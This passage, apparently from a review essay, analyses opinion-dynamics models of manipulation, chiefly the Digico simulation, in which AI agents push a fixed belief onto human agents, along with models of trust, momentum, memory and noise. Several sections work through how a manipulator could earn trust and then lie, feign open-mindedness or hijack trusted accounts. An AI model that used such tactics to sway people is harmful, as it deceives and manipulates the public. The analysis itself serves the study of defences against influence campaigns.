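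At first, the other agents mostly talked to and about agents they already knew well. In a network of overlapping social circles, the manipulator often reached a reputation above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an equally dishonest agent without its strategy typically got about 0.4. Then Kainz and colleagues had the other agents choose whom to talk about at random, while still choosing whom to talk to as before. The manipulator remained central in the network, but its reputation fell to about 0.1. An agent that nobody knew anything about would have stayed near 0.5, so the others had learned enough to distrust the manipulator.

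Using random topics did not cleanly separate attention from persuasion, because it also made the other agents talk about the manipulator less often, which is a loss of one kind of attention. Before that change, the manipulator was the main subject of conversation in every type of network. Where everyone talked to everyone, it took part in only a small proportion of the conversations, yet its reputation was usually between 0.5 and 0.95. In the other networks, a manipulator that took part in more conversations generally had a better reputation, and when agents formed long chains, its reputation collapsed if it was not central enough. Digico has nothing comparable to the blush, so seeing more of the AIs gives humans no evidence against them.

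Bossens and colleagues recommend three measures against both propaganda and AI dominance in views: limiting how many videos a channel can post, preventing people from running multiple accounts, and making recommendation systems distribute views more evenly. In their results, though, removing the AIs' advantages in posting, evolution and influence would lower the target-belief share only from 49% to 48%. Limits on multiple accounts might do more, since they could reduce the number of stubborn agents, which stayed at ten in all of these runs.

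### What the model leaves out

Bossens and colleagues did not check their results against the behaviour of real users. They say they cannot guarantee a match, and they present Digico as a tool for exploring plausible mechanisms rather than as conclusive evidence. The 48% figure therefore does not estimate how many people a real campaign would convince. The comparison between 48% and 49% is more informative, but it also depends on the belief rule and the length of the runs.

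The researchers also acknowledge that they heavily simplified messages and beliefs. A video in Digico is a single digit, so it cannot contain a good or bad argument, and every agent reads it the same way. The framework has a place for outside events such as elections, wars and product failures, but the experiments leave them out, so agents change their minds only in response to one another's messages. The platform also does not respond while the AIs are operating. The researchers suggest adding a "control agent" that would try to keep the range of beliefs healthy, but they have not built one.

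"The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs" gave the AIs only a twofold speed advantage, and notes that real systems might be thousands of times faster than people. Its results suggest that greater speed would bring the AIs more views, but give little reason to expect many more converts.

The AIs make up a third of the population, all promote the same belief, and face no equally stubborn opposing group. Few real campaigns have all of these advantages. The researchers also ran the model with 300 agents, a third of them AIs, and gave the AIs every advantage and a fixed belief of 0. The AIs still got 79% of the views, but only 12% of the humans ended at 0.

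## How much depends on the way people revise their trust in sources?

In Digico, the rule for revising trust affected persuasion far more than the AIs' speed or influence did, but it hardly changed the AIs' share of the views.

### Four weight updates

At the start of a run, each listener *i* gives each sender *j* a random belief weight between 0 and 1. At every step, the program adds an amount $\Delta W_{ij}$ to that weight. For three of the four weight updates, the amount is

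$$\Delta W_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{fixed} \\ \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1) & \text{random} \\ \max(r_j - r_i,\ 0) & \text{reward-following, if } i \text{ has just seen } j\text{'s message} \end{cases}$$

Here ε is a newly drawn random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two agents' rewards at that step, $r_j$ and $r_i$, consist mostly of views, so trust that follows rewards mostly tracks popularity. The fourth rule, momentum, carries a fifth of a weight's last change into the next change and adds a little noise.

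| Weight update | Humans at 0 when AIs have no advantages | Humans at 0 when AIs have every advantage and believe 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3% ± 3 | 72% ± 8 |
| Momentum | 3% ± 3 | 68% ± 8 |
| Reward-following | 6% ± 2 | 35% ± 1 |
| Random | 6% ± 1 | 22% ± 1 |

The numbers after ± show the spread between runs. Bossens and colleagues report three runs per entry for this comparison, each with a different random seed, but the averages match their ten-seed results to four decimal places, so ten runs is more likely. The four-point gap between fixed and momentum weights is smaller than the spread and could be chance. The other gaps are at least four times the spread.

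### Why fixed weights help the AIs

If the weights are fixed, the same few sources have the most influence on each listener for the whole run. Suppose a listener whose belief is 1 sees the message 0 from three AIs whose weights add up to 1.8. If we ignore the fourth message and the possibility of staying at 1, the belief rule gives a 99.9% chance of moving to 0. The chance is 25% if the three weights add up to only 0.2, and 11% if the listener doesn't trust the AIs at all.

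With fixed weights, a listener who trusts these AIs now will trust them just as much 10,000 steps later, so the AIs can soon reverse any random move away from 0. If trust keeps changing, a single step of low trust may be enough for the listener to leave 0. The listener might then move to 7 or 8, where the same AIs have much less influence.

This explanation assumes that the random rule keeps reshuffling trust, but the printed formula doesn't quite do that. It adds each step's noise to all the earlier noise, and the paper gives no upper or lower limit for the weights. After 50,000 steps, a typical weight would have moved by roughly 200. A source with a weight of 200 would remain trusted for thousands of steps, and a source with a negative weight would repel listeners, so the formula as printed describes people with intense loyalties and hatreds. If the program keeps the weights between 0 and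 1, however, noise this large does amount to a nearly fresh draw at each step, and people have no lasting opinion of anybody.

The 35% figure for reward-following weights is harder to explain. AIs together get 84% of the 120 views per step, so an average AI gets about ten views and an average human about one. Each time a typical human sees an AI's message, the AI's weight should rise by about nine, and weights never fall under this rule. Taken literally, the formula should bring almost everyone to 0.

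An upper limit on the weights could account for the lower figure. Even an unpopular channel sometimes gets more views than the listener's own, so over 50,000 steps nearly every weight would reach the limit, and the AIs' popularity would no longer give them extra trust. Raising every weight also favours messages close to the listener's own belief. For example, if a listener at 5 sees 0 from three AIs and 4 from one human, the chance of moving to 0 falls from 19% when every sender has a weight of 0.5 to 11% when every sender has a weight of 1. Bossens and colleagues did find separate clusters of belief under this rule when the AIs' fixed beliefs were scattered, though they attribute the clusters to the belief-violation penalty.

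### Is random trust a defence?

The AIs did worst with random weights, but propaganda still more than tripled the share of humans at 0, from 6% to 22%. Random weights also brought the humans little benefit. Without AI advantages, the humans ended up spread almost evenly over the ten beliefs, which Bossens and colleagues describe as possibly healthy diversity but also a potential lack of consensus.

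The same rule would also keep people from accepting good advice. If we call the ten AIs doctors and let 0 stand for the correct treatment, the equations stay the same, and random trust now keeps 78% of the patients from the right answer. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, point out that their equations allow a similar reversal, in which the stubborn agents are scientists who have found the truth. Digico doesn't designate any belief as true, so its results can't measure the harm of ignoring reliable sources.

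Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that a group can reach the truth even while its members change how much weight they give one another. In their model, each agent keeps receiving private evidence, and the agents' combined evidence is enough to identify the truth. The proof also requires a fixed network in which information can travel from anyone to anyone, and changes in trust that are set in advance. A stubborn agent would block the flow of information, so the result does not extend to manipulation. Digico's humans also lack the private evidence these agents receive, and have only one another's messages to go on.

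### Fewer sources and more sources

Bossens and colleagues also tested *belief sparsity*, the proportion of sources that cannot affect a listener's belief. When they cut each listener off from half of the sources, the target-belief share rose to about 85% under fixed and momentum weights. It rose by about 15 percentage points under reward-following weights and by less than one point under random weights.

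The cut removed the half of the sources least likely to change the listener's belief, a likelihood that depends on both trust and distance. For a listener near 0, these tend to be sources with distant messages, which are also the ones that could draw the listener away from 0. The experiment therefore represents people who stop believing all but their favourite sources, and it doesn't show that following fewer channels is dangerous in itself. The cut probably had so little effect under random weights because a source that is among the weakest at one step may be among the strongest at the next.

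The run with 100 AIs and 200 humans seems to show the opposite effect. Only 12% of the humans ended at 0, close to the 10% expected by chance, and the choice of weight update made little difference. Bossens and colleagues, who ran this version with three seeds, attribute the result to listeners believing a much wider variety of sources.

That explanation is doubtful, because the paper lists four messages per step for every agent and reports no change to that number for the larger population. About three of a listener's four messages still came from AIs. They came from a larger group of AIs, so a listener would see a particular one about once in 30 steps instead of once in three. But the belief rule counts only the messages that a listener has just seen, so three unfamiliar AIs influence the listener as much as three familiar ones with the same weights.

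The results without propaganda suggest another explanation, which is that messages of every kind, including those between humans, lost most of their effect in the large population. In the small population, 5% of humans ended at 0, because the rules draw people away from the ends of the scale. In the large one, 10% did, with hardly any variation between runs.

Smaller belief weights would reduce the AIs' influence in a larger population. If the program divides a fixed amount of trust among all the sources, each source gets a tenth of the weight when there are ten times as many. A listener at 5 who sees 0 from three AIs has a 36% chance of moving to 0 if each AI has a weight of 0.5. With weights of 0.05, the chance is 13%, barely above the 11% for AIs with no influence. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not mention such a division. Researchers could test it by raising the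 belief factor tenfold in the larger population. If the AIs then regained their influence, the smaller weights rather than the number of sources would have protected people.

Bossens and colleagues advise people to take many channels' opinions into account. This may be good advice, but their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The random rule changes how much listeners trust each source but doesn't give them more sources to consider, and the result for the larger population may be due to weaker messages.

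### Trust that a source has to earn

None of Digico's rules takes into account whether a source has been right or helpful. Other models base trust on a source's record, which is an obvious possible defence against manipulation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) proposes "dynamic trust" to protect groups of language-model agents, because in its equations a group is safer when the other agents give a stubborn adversary less weight. But a manipulator might earn trust with good messages and then exploit it with bad ones.

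Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks*, modelled people who recommend products to one another. A listener compares each recommendation with their own verdict on the product. If both are a plain like or dislike, the listener's trust *T* in the source changes as follows:

$$T \;\to\; 0.75\,T + 0.25 \ \text{ if they agree}, \qquad T \;\to\; 0.75\,T - 0.25 \ \text{ if they disagree}$$

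Trust ranges from 0 to 1. Trust in a new source starts at 0 and takes eight good recommendations to reach 0.9. Three bad ones then bring it back to 0.

Walter and colleagues simulated only honest agents and left malicious ones to future work, but the formula shows how a manipulator could regain a listener's trust after misleading them. One bad recommendation lowers trust from 0.9 to about 0.43, and six good ones restore it. A manipulator could therefore mislead the listener once in every seven recommendations indefinitely, or more often if it accepted a lower level of trust.

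The rule also depends on feedback. Someone who buys a bad kettle finds out within days, but someone who believes a false story about a distant war may never find out, in which case the source loses no trust. Walter and colleagues tested their method on data from about 29,000 users of the review site Epinions, where it predicted ratings about as well as a standard method. This result is evidence about the quality of the recommendations, but not about how people revise their trust.

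In *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (Eger, 2018), agents base trust on accuracy. They discuss one topic after another and average their beliefs using DeGroot's rule. After each topic, they learn the truth and add a fixed amount to the weight of everyone whose belief was close to it. They then rescale the weights to add up to 1 and carry them over to the next topic.

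A manipulator could exploit the way trust carries over from one topic to the next. Suppose a listener gives ten sources a weight of 0.1 each, adds 0.1 for each correct answer, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the manipulator alone is right on five topics in a row, its weight rises to 0.44. It can then lie about a sixth topic while holding almost half of the listener's trust. The rule deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so the manipulator loses weight only when others gain it. After the lie, its weight falls to 0.23 if all nine other sources were right, falls to 0.40 if one was, and stays at 0.44 if none were. The manipulator therefore loses the least trust by lying about hard questions, which few others answer correctly. Eger also allows a version in which a correct answer earns more trust when few others had it, which would help a manipulator with inside information.

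Eger's own agents do not plan anything like this, but some start each topic with a systematic error. Even so, the group's consensus is generally a mixture of the biased and unbiased agents' beliefs, and it can be arbitrarily far from the truth if enough agents are biased. Part of the problem arises when listeners check accuracy only after the discussion has produced a consensus. By then everyone holds the same belief, so agents who started far from the truth earn as much trust as those who started close to it.

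Trust that grows with similarity is easier still to earn, since a source only has to agree with the listener. When Eger added this tendency to simulations, groups had more difficulty reaching the truth. As under bounded confidence, a bot that always sends the same message cannot influence people whose beliefs are far from that message, but a flexible agent could begin by agreeing and then shift gradually. If a listener moves halfway towards such an agent's stated opinion in each round, the agent can keep that opinion 10 points ahead of the listener's and move the listener 5 points per round.

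Most of these models record trust as a single number, so a source that has betrayed a listener can end up with the same score as a stranger. In the model by Walter and colleagues, both have a trust of 0 and need eight good recommendations to reach 0.9. *Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating* (2026) keeps trust and distrust separate, so a listener can strongly trust and strongly distrust the same source. The balance between them determines how much the listener relies on that source, and the conflict between them counts as uncertainty. A model of this kind could make trust harder to regain after a betrayal than to earn the first time.

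### Trust that spreads from person to person

People may also learn how trusting to be from those around them. Douven and Hegselmann built this into a bounded confidence model with a true value that some agents can investigate. Truth-seekers combine evidence about the true value with the average opinion of everyone within range. Free riders use only the average. Campaigners are stubborn agents with a false belief. In one version, everyone keeps the same range throughout. In the other, truth-seekers and free riders start with random ranges, and in each round they adopt the average range of the agents they listen to.

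Campaigners listen to nobody, so their range is 0, which lowers the average range. Suppose six truth-seekers, each with a range of 0.2, are already at the truth and four campaigners are 0.18 away. Each truth-seeker's new range is the average over all ten, 6 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.12. If a truth-seeker gives half the weight to evidence, its belief moves about 0.04 towards the campaigners, who are then 0.14 away and out of range.

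Letting the ranges change worked very well against subtle falsehoods. With the truth at 0.65, campaigners at 0.75 and a constant range of 0.1, almost no truth-seekers ended at the truth, but almost all of them did when the ranges could change. Douven and Hegselmann counted a belief as true only if it was within 0.001 of the truth, so some of the failures may have been near misses, but a measure of total error showed a similar pattern. In another set of simulations, campaigners 0.2 from the truth raised the truth-seekers' total squared error from 15.8 to 21.5 with constant ranges. With changing ranges, the error was 15.6.

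When the campaigners promoted a more blatant falsehood, at 0.9, letting ranges change made little difference and may have done slight harm. Few truth-seekers would have listened to such distant campaigners anyway. In some settings, it also led more free riders to adopt the campaigners' belief, because a free rider close to the campaigners narrows its range too and may then listen only to them. Douven and Hegselmann conclude that no single defence works in general, and they expect a "cat-and-mouse game" in which campaigners switch between subtle and blatant lies as the public adapts.

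Campaigners in this model cannot earn trust through good conduct, because agents listen to anyone whose opinion is close enough to their own. Campaigners lose listeners for being closed-minded, whether or not they are wrong, so a scientist who refused to give up a well-tested result would lose listeners too. A bot could also pretend to be open-minded. If the four campaigners in the example appeared to have a range of 0.4, the truth-seeker's range would rise to 0.28 instead of falling to 0.12, and it would keep listening to them.

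## What does momentum in trust or belief do?

*Momentum* is the tendency of a quantity to keep changing in the same direction. If a listener's trust in a source rose in the last round, momentum raises it a little more in this one. In Digico, trust with momentum protected people only slightly better than trust that never changed. With momentum, 68% of the humans ended at the AIs' belief, compared with 72% when trust was fixed.

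Modellers also use "inertia" and "memory" for features that can look similar but work differently. With belief inertia, a person keeps part of their old belief in each round, which slows change instead of continuing it. In models with memory, a message continues to affect a person's belief for some rounds after it arrives.

### Trust that keeps drifting

Digico's momentum rule changes the weight that listener *i* gives to sender *j* as follows:

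$$W_{ij} \;\to\; W_{ij} + 0.2\,\Delta W_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.05. At the start of a run, the program draws each $\Delta W_{ij}$ at random between −0.1 and 0.1. This initial change in trust does not depend on what the sender says or how popular it is, so a listener may come to trust one AI and distrust another by chance.

Bossens and colleagues do not make clear whether $\Delta W_{ij}$ keeps its first value or takes the value of the latest change at each step. Over 50,000 steps, the two readings give very different results:

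| | First value kept | Value renewed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total effect of the first push | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Typical total effect of noise | 11 | 14 |

If the first value stays, a sender with an initial push of 0.1 gains 0.02 at every step, or 1,000 over the run of 50,000 steps. The noise mostly cancels out, typically adding up to only about 11 (0.05 × √50,000). The gap between a typical pair of senders grows by about 0.013 per step, so after 500 steps, or 1% of the run, it has grown by almost 7, while noise has typically moved it by less than 2. Each listener's ranking of the senders is therefore mostly settled very early.

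If the program updates the value at each step, a push of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the weight, then 0.004, then 0.0008, for a total of only 0.025. Part of each random shock also carries over to later steps, so the shock eventually adds 1.25 times its own size. Noise then determines the ranking, and the first push soon makes no difference.

The published result fits the first reading, because a ranking that freezes early is close to one that never changes, but this is an inference from the numbers. bossdm's published code could settle the question, but its README does not describe the weight updates.

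The inference also depends on whether the program limits the weights. Without limits, constant drift would lead any given listener to put a large negative weight on about half of the AIs, and those AIs would push the listener away from 0. That is hard to reconcile with 68% of humans ending at 0. If the program keeps the weights between 0 and 1, the weights of about half of the AIs drift towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so the average stays near 0.5, as it does under fixed weights.

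But limits also make the second reading more plausible. Noise would take about 250 steps to move a weight from one limit to the other, while beliefs can change at every step. Trust that changes so slowly might give nearly the same result as fixed trust, so the 68% is better evidence about lasting trust than about momentum. A stronger test would raise the momentum factor above 0.2. With renewed values and a factor of 0.95, momentum would add 1.9 to the weight after a push of 0.1, instead of 0.025.

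### Beliefs that partly persist

DeGroot's averaging rule already includes some belief inertia, since Ann gives a weight of 0.6 to her own opinion of the tram line. If she moves only half as far in each round, Ann, Ben and Cal settle at 51.7 instead of 58.4, because Ann started at 20 and Ben now hears her early views for longer. If Cal is a stubborn agent at 90, however, all three still end at 90. Ann's inertia gives her more influence over people who can change their minds, but it only delays the effect of a stubborn agent on her.

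Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, find something similar when people see only one another's public actions, such as votes or ratings. Each person has a private opinion between −1 and 1, and personal thresholds determine which action goes with which opinion. The private opinion changes by the rule

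$$x_i(t+1) = u_i(t) + \alpha_i\,\bigl(x_i(t) - u_i(t)\bigr)$$

where $u_i$ is the weighted average of the actions that person *i* sees, and $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, is the person's inertia.

A group whose members listen mostly to one another can have the same effect as stubborn people, although this model has none. Munif and colleagues prove that a group will keep its shared action, whatever everyone else does, if and only if each member gives the group enough weight. An outsider who gives such a group more than a certain weight will permanently adopt its action. The required weights depend on people's thresholds but not on their inertia.

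Suppose the only actions are −1 and 1, and people switch when their private opinion crosses 0. An outsider gives 60% of the weight to a group that always chooses 1. Even if everyone else chooses −1, the weighted average of the actions the outsider sees is 0.2, so the outsider's opinion must eventually become positive. Inertia affects only how long this takes. The proof guarantees that the outsider will choose 1 within 4 rounds if the inertia α is 0.5, within 11 if it is 0.8, and within 230 if it is 0.99.

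One simulation by Munif and colleagues shows how much more the thresholds can matter. In a network of eleven people, four began with a moderately positive action and the other seven with the most negative one. Everyone had an inertia of 0.8. When people had different thresholds, all seven had permanently adopted the action of the first four by round 30. When everyone had the average thresholds instead, none of the seven did.

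A delay can still protect people if the campaign ends before they switch. Suppose the outsider in the two-action example starts at −1, and the group's pressure lasts for 100 rounds. With an inertia of 0.8, the outsider switches after 9 rounds. With 0.99, switching would take 179 rounds, so the campaign ends first. But inertia also slows the return of people who have already switched, and a converted group may sustain itself after the manipulators leave.

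### Messages that people remember

Singh and colleagues give people a limited memory of what others have said. In each round, everyone says "yes" or "no". Person *i* remembers *M* of person *j*'s past statements and forms an impression of *j* from them:

$$X_{ij} = c_1 + c_2 \times (\text{number of remembered "yes" statements})$$

The constant $c_1$ is the part of the bias that no message removes. Person *i* then says "yes" with a probability equal to the weighted average of these impressions. Without bots, everyone's probability settles at

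$$p^* = \frac{c_1}{1-c_2 M}$$

When $c_2$ is positive, a single bot raises support only if its fixed bias exceeds this level. If $c_1$ is 0.2 and $c_2$ is 0.1, the level is 0.25 for people who remember two statements, 0.4 for those who remember five and 0.67 for those who remember seven. A bot that says "yes" half the time would therefore raise support in the first two populations and lower it in the third.

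Longer memory raises the level here because each remembered "yes" adds to the total and a remembered "no" subtracts nothing. Singh and colleagues also describe a version in which people's statements work like draws from an urn of coloured balls, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the length of memory. In that version, longer memory moves the level towards 0.5 from either side. Longer memory can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on how people use what they remember.

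Memory also affects how far a bot moves people. If everyone gives the bot a weight of *w*, it closes this fraction of the distance between $p^*$ and its own bias:

$$\frac{w}{1-(1-w)\,c_2 M}$$

With 10% of the weight and the same constants as before, the bot closes 12% of the distance when people remember two statements, 18% when they remember five and 27% when they remember seven. People who rely more on remembered statements pass more of the bot's influence on to one another, and their constant bias holds them back less.

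Delays make beliefs settle more slowly but don't change the final level, which depends on how many statements people remember, not how old the statements are. If people remember a single statement from twenty rounds ago instead of one from two rounds ago, their beliefs take ten times as long to settle. Every statement eventually drops out of memory, so a bot gains no permanent advantage by arriving first.

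### People who grow more stubborn

People in the models by Munif and Singh are as open to influence in the thousandth round as in the first. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, let them become more stubborn, citing evidence that political views change more easily in early adulthood than later in life. When a person with belief θ sees a post expressing the opinion *Y*, the belief changes to

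$$(1-\omega(t))\,\theta + \omega(t)\,Y$$

and the weight ω(*t*) can shrink over time. If the person sees one post per round and ω(*t*) is 1/(*t* + 1), the belief is the plain average of every post seen so far.

Hunter and Zaman prove that this growing stubbornness often doesn't preserve people's early views. If a chain of influence links every ordinary person to some stubborn agent, and the weights shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, expected beliefs eventually depend only on the network and the stubborn agents, not on people's starting beliefs or how fast they grow stubborn. The same happened in Ed's example when his trust in Dora fell slowly.

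Growing stubbornness can also steady the beliefs of people who hear from opposing sources. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, such a person's belief fluctuates forever. Hunter and Zaman prove that the fluctuations die out if the squares of the weights the person gives to successive posts add up to a finite total. Weights that shrink in proportion to 1/*t* meet this condition, and someone who sees equally many posts at 0 and at 1 then settles at 0.5.

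Beliefs can approach their final values very slowly, though. For weights of roughly *c*/*t*, with *c* large enough, Hunter and Zaman prove that the typical distance from the final beliefs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t*. Halving this bound takes about four times as many rounds, so each halving takes longer than the last, unlike with constant weights.

### Early and late manipulators

When people become harder to influence over time, they are better protected from manipulators who arrive late, but the influence of those who arrive early is harder to undo. Suppose someone's belief is the average of all the posts they have seen, and they have seen 1,000 posts at 0 when a bot posting at 1 takes over their feed. The bot needs 1,000 posts to bring their belief to 0.5 and 9,000 to bring it to 0.9. If the person instead gave every new post a constant weight of 1%, the bot would need only 69 and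 230 posts. If the bot had written the first 1,000 posts, an honest source at 0 would need 1,000 posts to bring the average back down to 0.5 and 9,000 to bring it to 0.1.

In this example, the order affects only the speed, but it can also affect the final belief if stubbornness grows faster. Suppose a listener starts at 0 and gives the first message a weight of 1/4, the second 1/9, the third 1/16, and so on, as in the version of Ed's story where he never reached Dora's belief. If an honest source at 0 sends the first eight messages and a bot at 1 sends all the others, the listener ends at 0.1. If they swap places, the listener ends at 0.4, so the bot has four times as much effect with eight early messages as with an unlimited number of late ones.

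Momentum in trust can give a similar advantage to whichever source comes first. Suppose a listener's trust in an honest source starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 per round. A manipulator arrives after 1,000 rounds and gains trust at the same rate. After another 100 rounds, the manipulator has about 8% of the listener's combined trust in the two sources, and after another 1,000 it has about a third. If the manipulator comes first, the honest source has to catch up instead. A cap on trust would remove most of this advantage, because the established source would stop gaining at the cap. With a cap of 1, the newcomer would catch up in 100 rounds.

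Digico can't show how much the order in which sources arrive matters. Its AIs are present from the first step, so no honest source can build trust before they arrive. That timing would help the AIs most if trust became fixed.

A late manipulator may also be able to get around people's growing stubbornness. It could target people who have just joined the network and are still easy to influence, or take over an account that people already trust. In these models, people give weight to the sender, so whoever controls the account would inherit that weight.

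## Does noise protect people or help the manipulator?

Noise can do either. Under bounded confidence, small random changes in people's beliefs help a manipulator reach people who would otherwise ignore it, while large ones can keep its message from having any lasting effect. Random changes in trust, a different kind of noise, left Digico's AIs with their fewest converts.

Noise matters much less under plain averaging with fixed weights. Random shifts cancel out on average, so a lone bot still brings people to its belief, though they fluctuate around it instead of settling exactly on it.

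### A group that drifts into range

Suppose ten people share a belief of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a bot stays at 0.6. In each round, as in Hegselmann and Krause's model, each person adopts the average of all beliefs within 0.2 of their own. The bot is out of range, so without noise the group never moves. With noise, each person's belief also shifts at random by up to 0.01 in either direction after the averaging.

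The ten shifts mostly cancel, so the group's average wanders by only about 0.002 per round. Sooner or later it reaches 0.4, and the bot comes within range. Each person then averages ten people and the bot, so the group moves 1/11 of the way towards the bot each round. The first move is 0.018, about ten times the typical drift, and the remaining distance halves roughly every seven rounds.

The group cannot move back out, because the pull would keep it within 0.11 of the bot even if every random shift were as large as possible and pointed away from the bot.

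The wait can be very long, though, averaging about 20,000 rounds in this example, or 55 years at one round per day. Half of such groups would get there within about a third of that time, but some first drift far in the wrong direction. Shifts of up to 0.02 would cut the average to about 5,000 rounds. A group of 100 people would take ten times as long as a group of ten, because more of the shifts cancel out. *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes* (2010) reports the same relationship in a pairwise model, where a group's centre drifts at a single person's rate divided by the number of people in the group.

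### How much noise brings camps together

Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, worked out how strong the noise can be before it stops bringing people together. Their model has no stubborn agents, and everyone's belief shifts at random in each round. They define "quasi-consensus" as a state in which everyone is within range of everyone else and stays that way.

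They prove that separate camps always merge in this sense if no shift is larger than half the range. If larger shifts sometimes occur in both directions, agreement never lasts. The critical strength for a range of 0.2 is therefore 0.1.

The limit on each random shift is half the range because two people can shift in opposite directions. Once everyone is within range of everyone else, they all calculate the same average, so only their latest shifts separate them. Two people are then at most twice the largest shift apart, which keeps them within range of each other in the next round.

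If only one person's belief is noisy, everyone else stays exactly on the average, and the gap is never more than one shift. Su, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Noise-based control of opinion dynamics* that the critical noise strength then equals the whole range. With two or more noisy people, it drops back to half the range. In their simulations of 20 people, noise in a single person was enough to merge the camps.

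These theorems guarantee that the camps merge after a finite time, but they give almost no information about how long it takes. The 2015 proof relies on there always being some chance that the noise pushes everyone towards the middle for many rounds in a row. For 20 people with a range of 0.2 and shifts of up to 0.02, that argument guarantees a probability of merging of only about 10⁻⁴⁹⁰ in any 40 rounds. The camps can also merge in more likely ways, and in a simulation with these settings three camps did become one.

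Su, Chen and Hong prove that the merged group keeps drifting across the whole opinion scale and reaches both ends again and again. Noise alone therefore brings people into agreement but doesn't keep them at any particular belief.

### One noisy person and one fixed leader

A stubborn agent can determine which belief a divided population settles on once its camps merge. Su, Chen and Yu (2016), in *Finite-Time Elimination of Disagreement of Opinion Dynamics via Covert Noise*, start with a population split into camps whose beliefs are too far apart to influence one another. They add random noise to one ordinary person's belief, and a "leader" whose belief never changes. The leader's belief lies beyond those of all the camps, and at first it influences nobody.

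Suppose the camps are at 0, 1.5 and 3, the range is 1, and the leader is at 4.01. The noisy person belongs to the camp at 0. That person's random shifts enter the camp's average, so the whole camp wanders until the noisy person comes within range of the camp at 1.5. The two camps merge and keep wandering. They absorb the camp at 3 in the same way and eventually come within range of the leader, who pulls them in. Su, Chen and Yu prove that everyone's belief ends up differing from the leader's by at most twice the largest random shift, and stays that close.

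The proof requires very weak noise, with shifts no larger than the range divided by twice the number of people. For ten people that is 5% of the range, and for a thousand it is 0.05%. The paper treats weak noise as an advantage because it is "covert", and suggests that it could be selected information or viewpoints that someone spreads deliberately. It presents the method as a way to reduce social conflict, but also mentions political elections and opening new markets for companies.

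Su, Chen and colleagues point out that noise can merge camps even if the person applying it knows nobody's opinion. Steering the merged group takes more knowledge of the population, because the leader must be beyond the last camp and the noise must start in the camp at the opposite end. A leader in the middle would hold the wandering camp in place, and camps on the far side might never hear from it. Su, Chen and Yu acknowledge that their strategy may fail in this case and suggest adding noise to more people.

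The waiting time also depends on whether the noise favours a direction. The belief scale in this model has no ends, so a group can drift arbitrarily far from the leader. If shifts in both directions are equally likely, the group always reaches the leader eventually, but the average wait is infinite. A slight bias towards the leader makes it finite. In the example with three camps and ten people, shifts between −0.048 and +0.05 give an average wait of at most about 52,000 rounds, according to the paper's formula. This bias moves one person's belief towards the leader by an average of 0.001 per round. That amounts to a very weak campaign aimed at one person, so it is not clear that the result is due to noise alone.

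### When noise keeps beliefs apart

Strong noise can prevent a manipulator from gathering any followers. Kolarijani, Proskurnikov and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions*, simulated 500 ordinary agents and 50 stubborn ones ("radicals"). The radicals' beliefs were close to 0.7, while the ordinary agents' beliefs were initially spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ordinary agents were influenced only by agents whose beliefs were within 0.1 of their own.

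| Noise level | Ordinary agents' beliefs late in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Four camps |
| 0.02 | Two camps |
| 0.03 or 0.04 | One camp, around the radicals' belief |
| 0.05 | Spread out, with almost no camps |

The radicals do best with moderate noise. With too little, they can't reach some camps, at least for the length of the simulation. With too much, people scatter faster than the radicals and their followers can draw them in. *Noisy continuous-opinion dynamics* (2009) describes a similar limit in a model without radicals, in which people occasionally jump to a random opinion. Above a critical jump rate, no groups form.

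The approximation that Kolarijani and colleagues use puts the critical noise level in this example between 0.043 and 0.051, depending on how evenly beliefs must spread before they count as disordered. This is close to half the range only by coincidence, because their noise level measures how fast beliefs diffuse over time, whereas Su, Chen and Hong's is the largest shift in a single round.

The critical noise level rises with the number of radicals, because a larger group attracts people more strongly and more noise is needed to disperse its followers. A manipulator could overcome noise that would otherwise protect people by adding more radicals, although each addition raises the critical level by less than the one before.

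This is not much protection either. When beliefs are spread evenly, about a fifth of people are within 0.1 of the radicals' belief at any moment by chance, and they soon drift away. Strong noise, like random trust, would also keep people from the truth.

Goddard, Gooding and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics*, found a similar pattern at low noise. A noise level of 0.02 left two camps, and 0.03 left one, around the radicals. But they also show that results can depend on how a model handles beliefs that noise pushes past the end of the scale. Some models join the ends into a circle, which makes the two most extreme beliefs neighbours. Kolarijani and colleagues avoid this by adding a mirror image of the population beyond each end, but people near an end then respond to their own reflections. Goddard and colleagues prefer to have beliefs bounce back from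 the ends.

The choice of boundary matters a great deal when two equal groups of radicals compete from 0.2 and 0.8. In settings where a single camp forms with walls, that camp sits in the middle, at 0.5. With a circle or mirror images, people gather at the extremes instead.

Even with walls, a tiny advantage in numbers can decide where the camp ends up. When Goddard and colleagues gave the radicals at 0.8 a 50.1% share and those at 0.2 a 49.9% share, the camp first formed in the middle and then moved to 0.8. If people averaged the two sides, weighted by size, they would settle at 0.5006.

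Adding radicals can also backfire when noise is low. With a range of 0.275 and noise of 0.02, radicals equal to 6.25% of the ordinary population eventually gathered everyone around them, but at 7.5% the population ended up in two camps. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the larger group of radicals attracted the people near it so quickly that it separated them from everyone else.

### What noise could be in people

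Starnini and colleagues point out that noise can mean many things in opinion models. Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise and opinion dynamics*, distinguish four kinds by where they enter a conversation:

- People sometimes listen to someone they would normally ignore, or ignore someone they would normally listen to.
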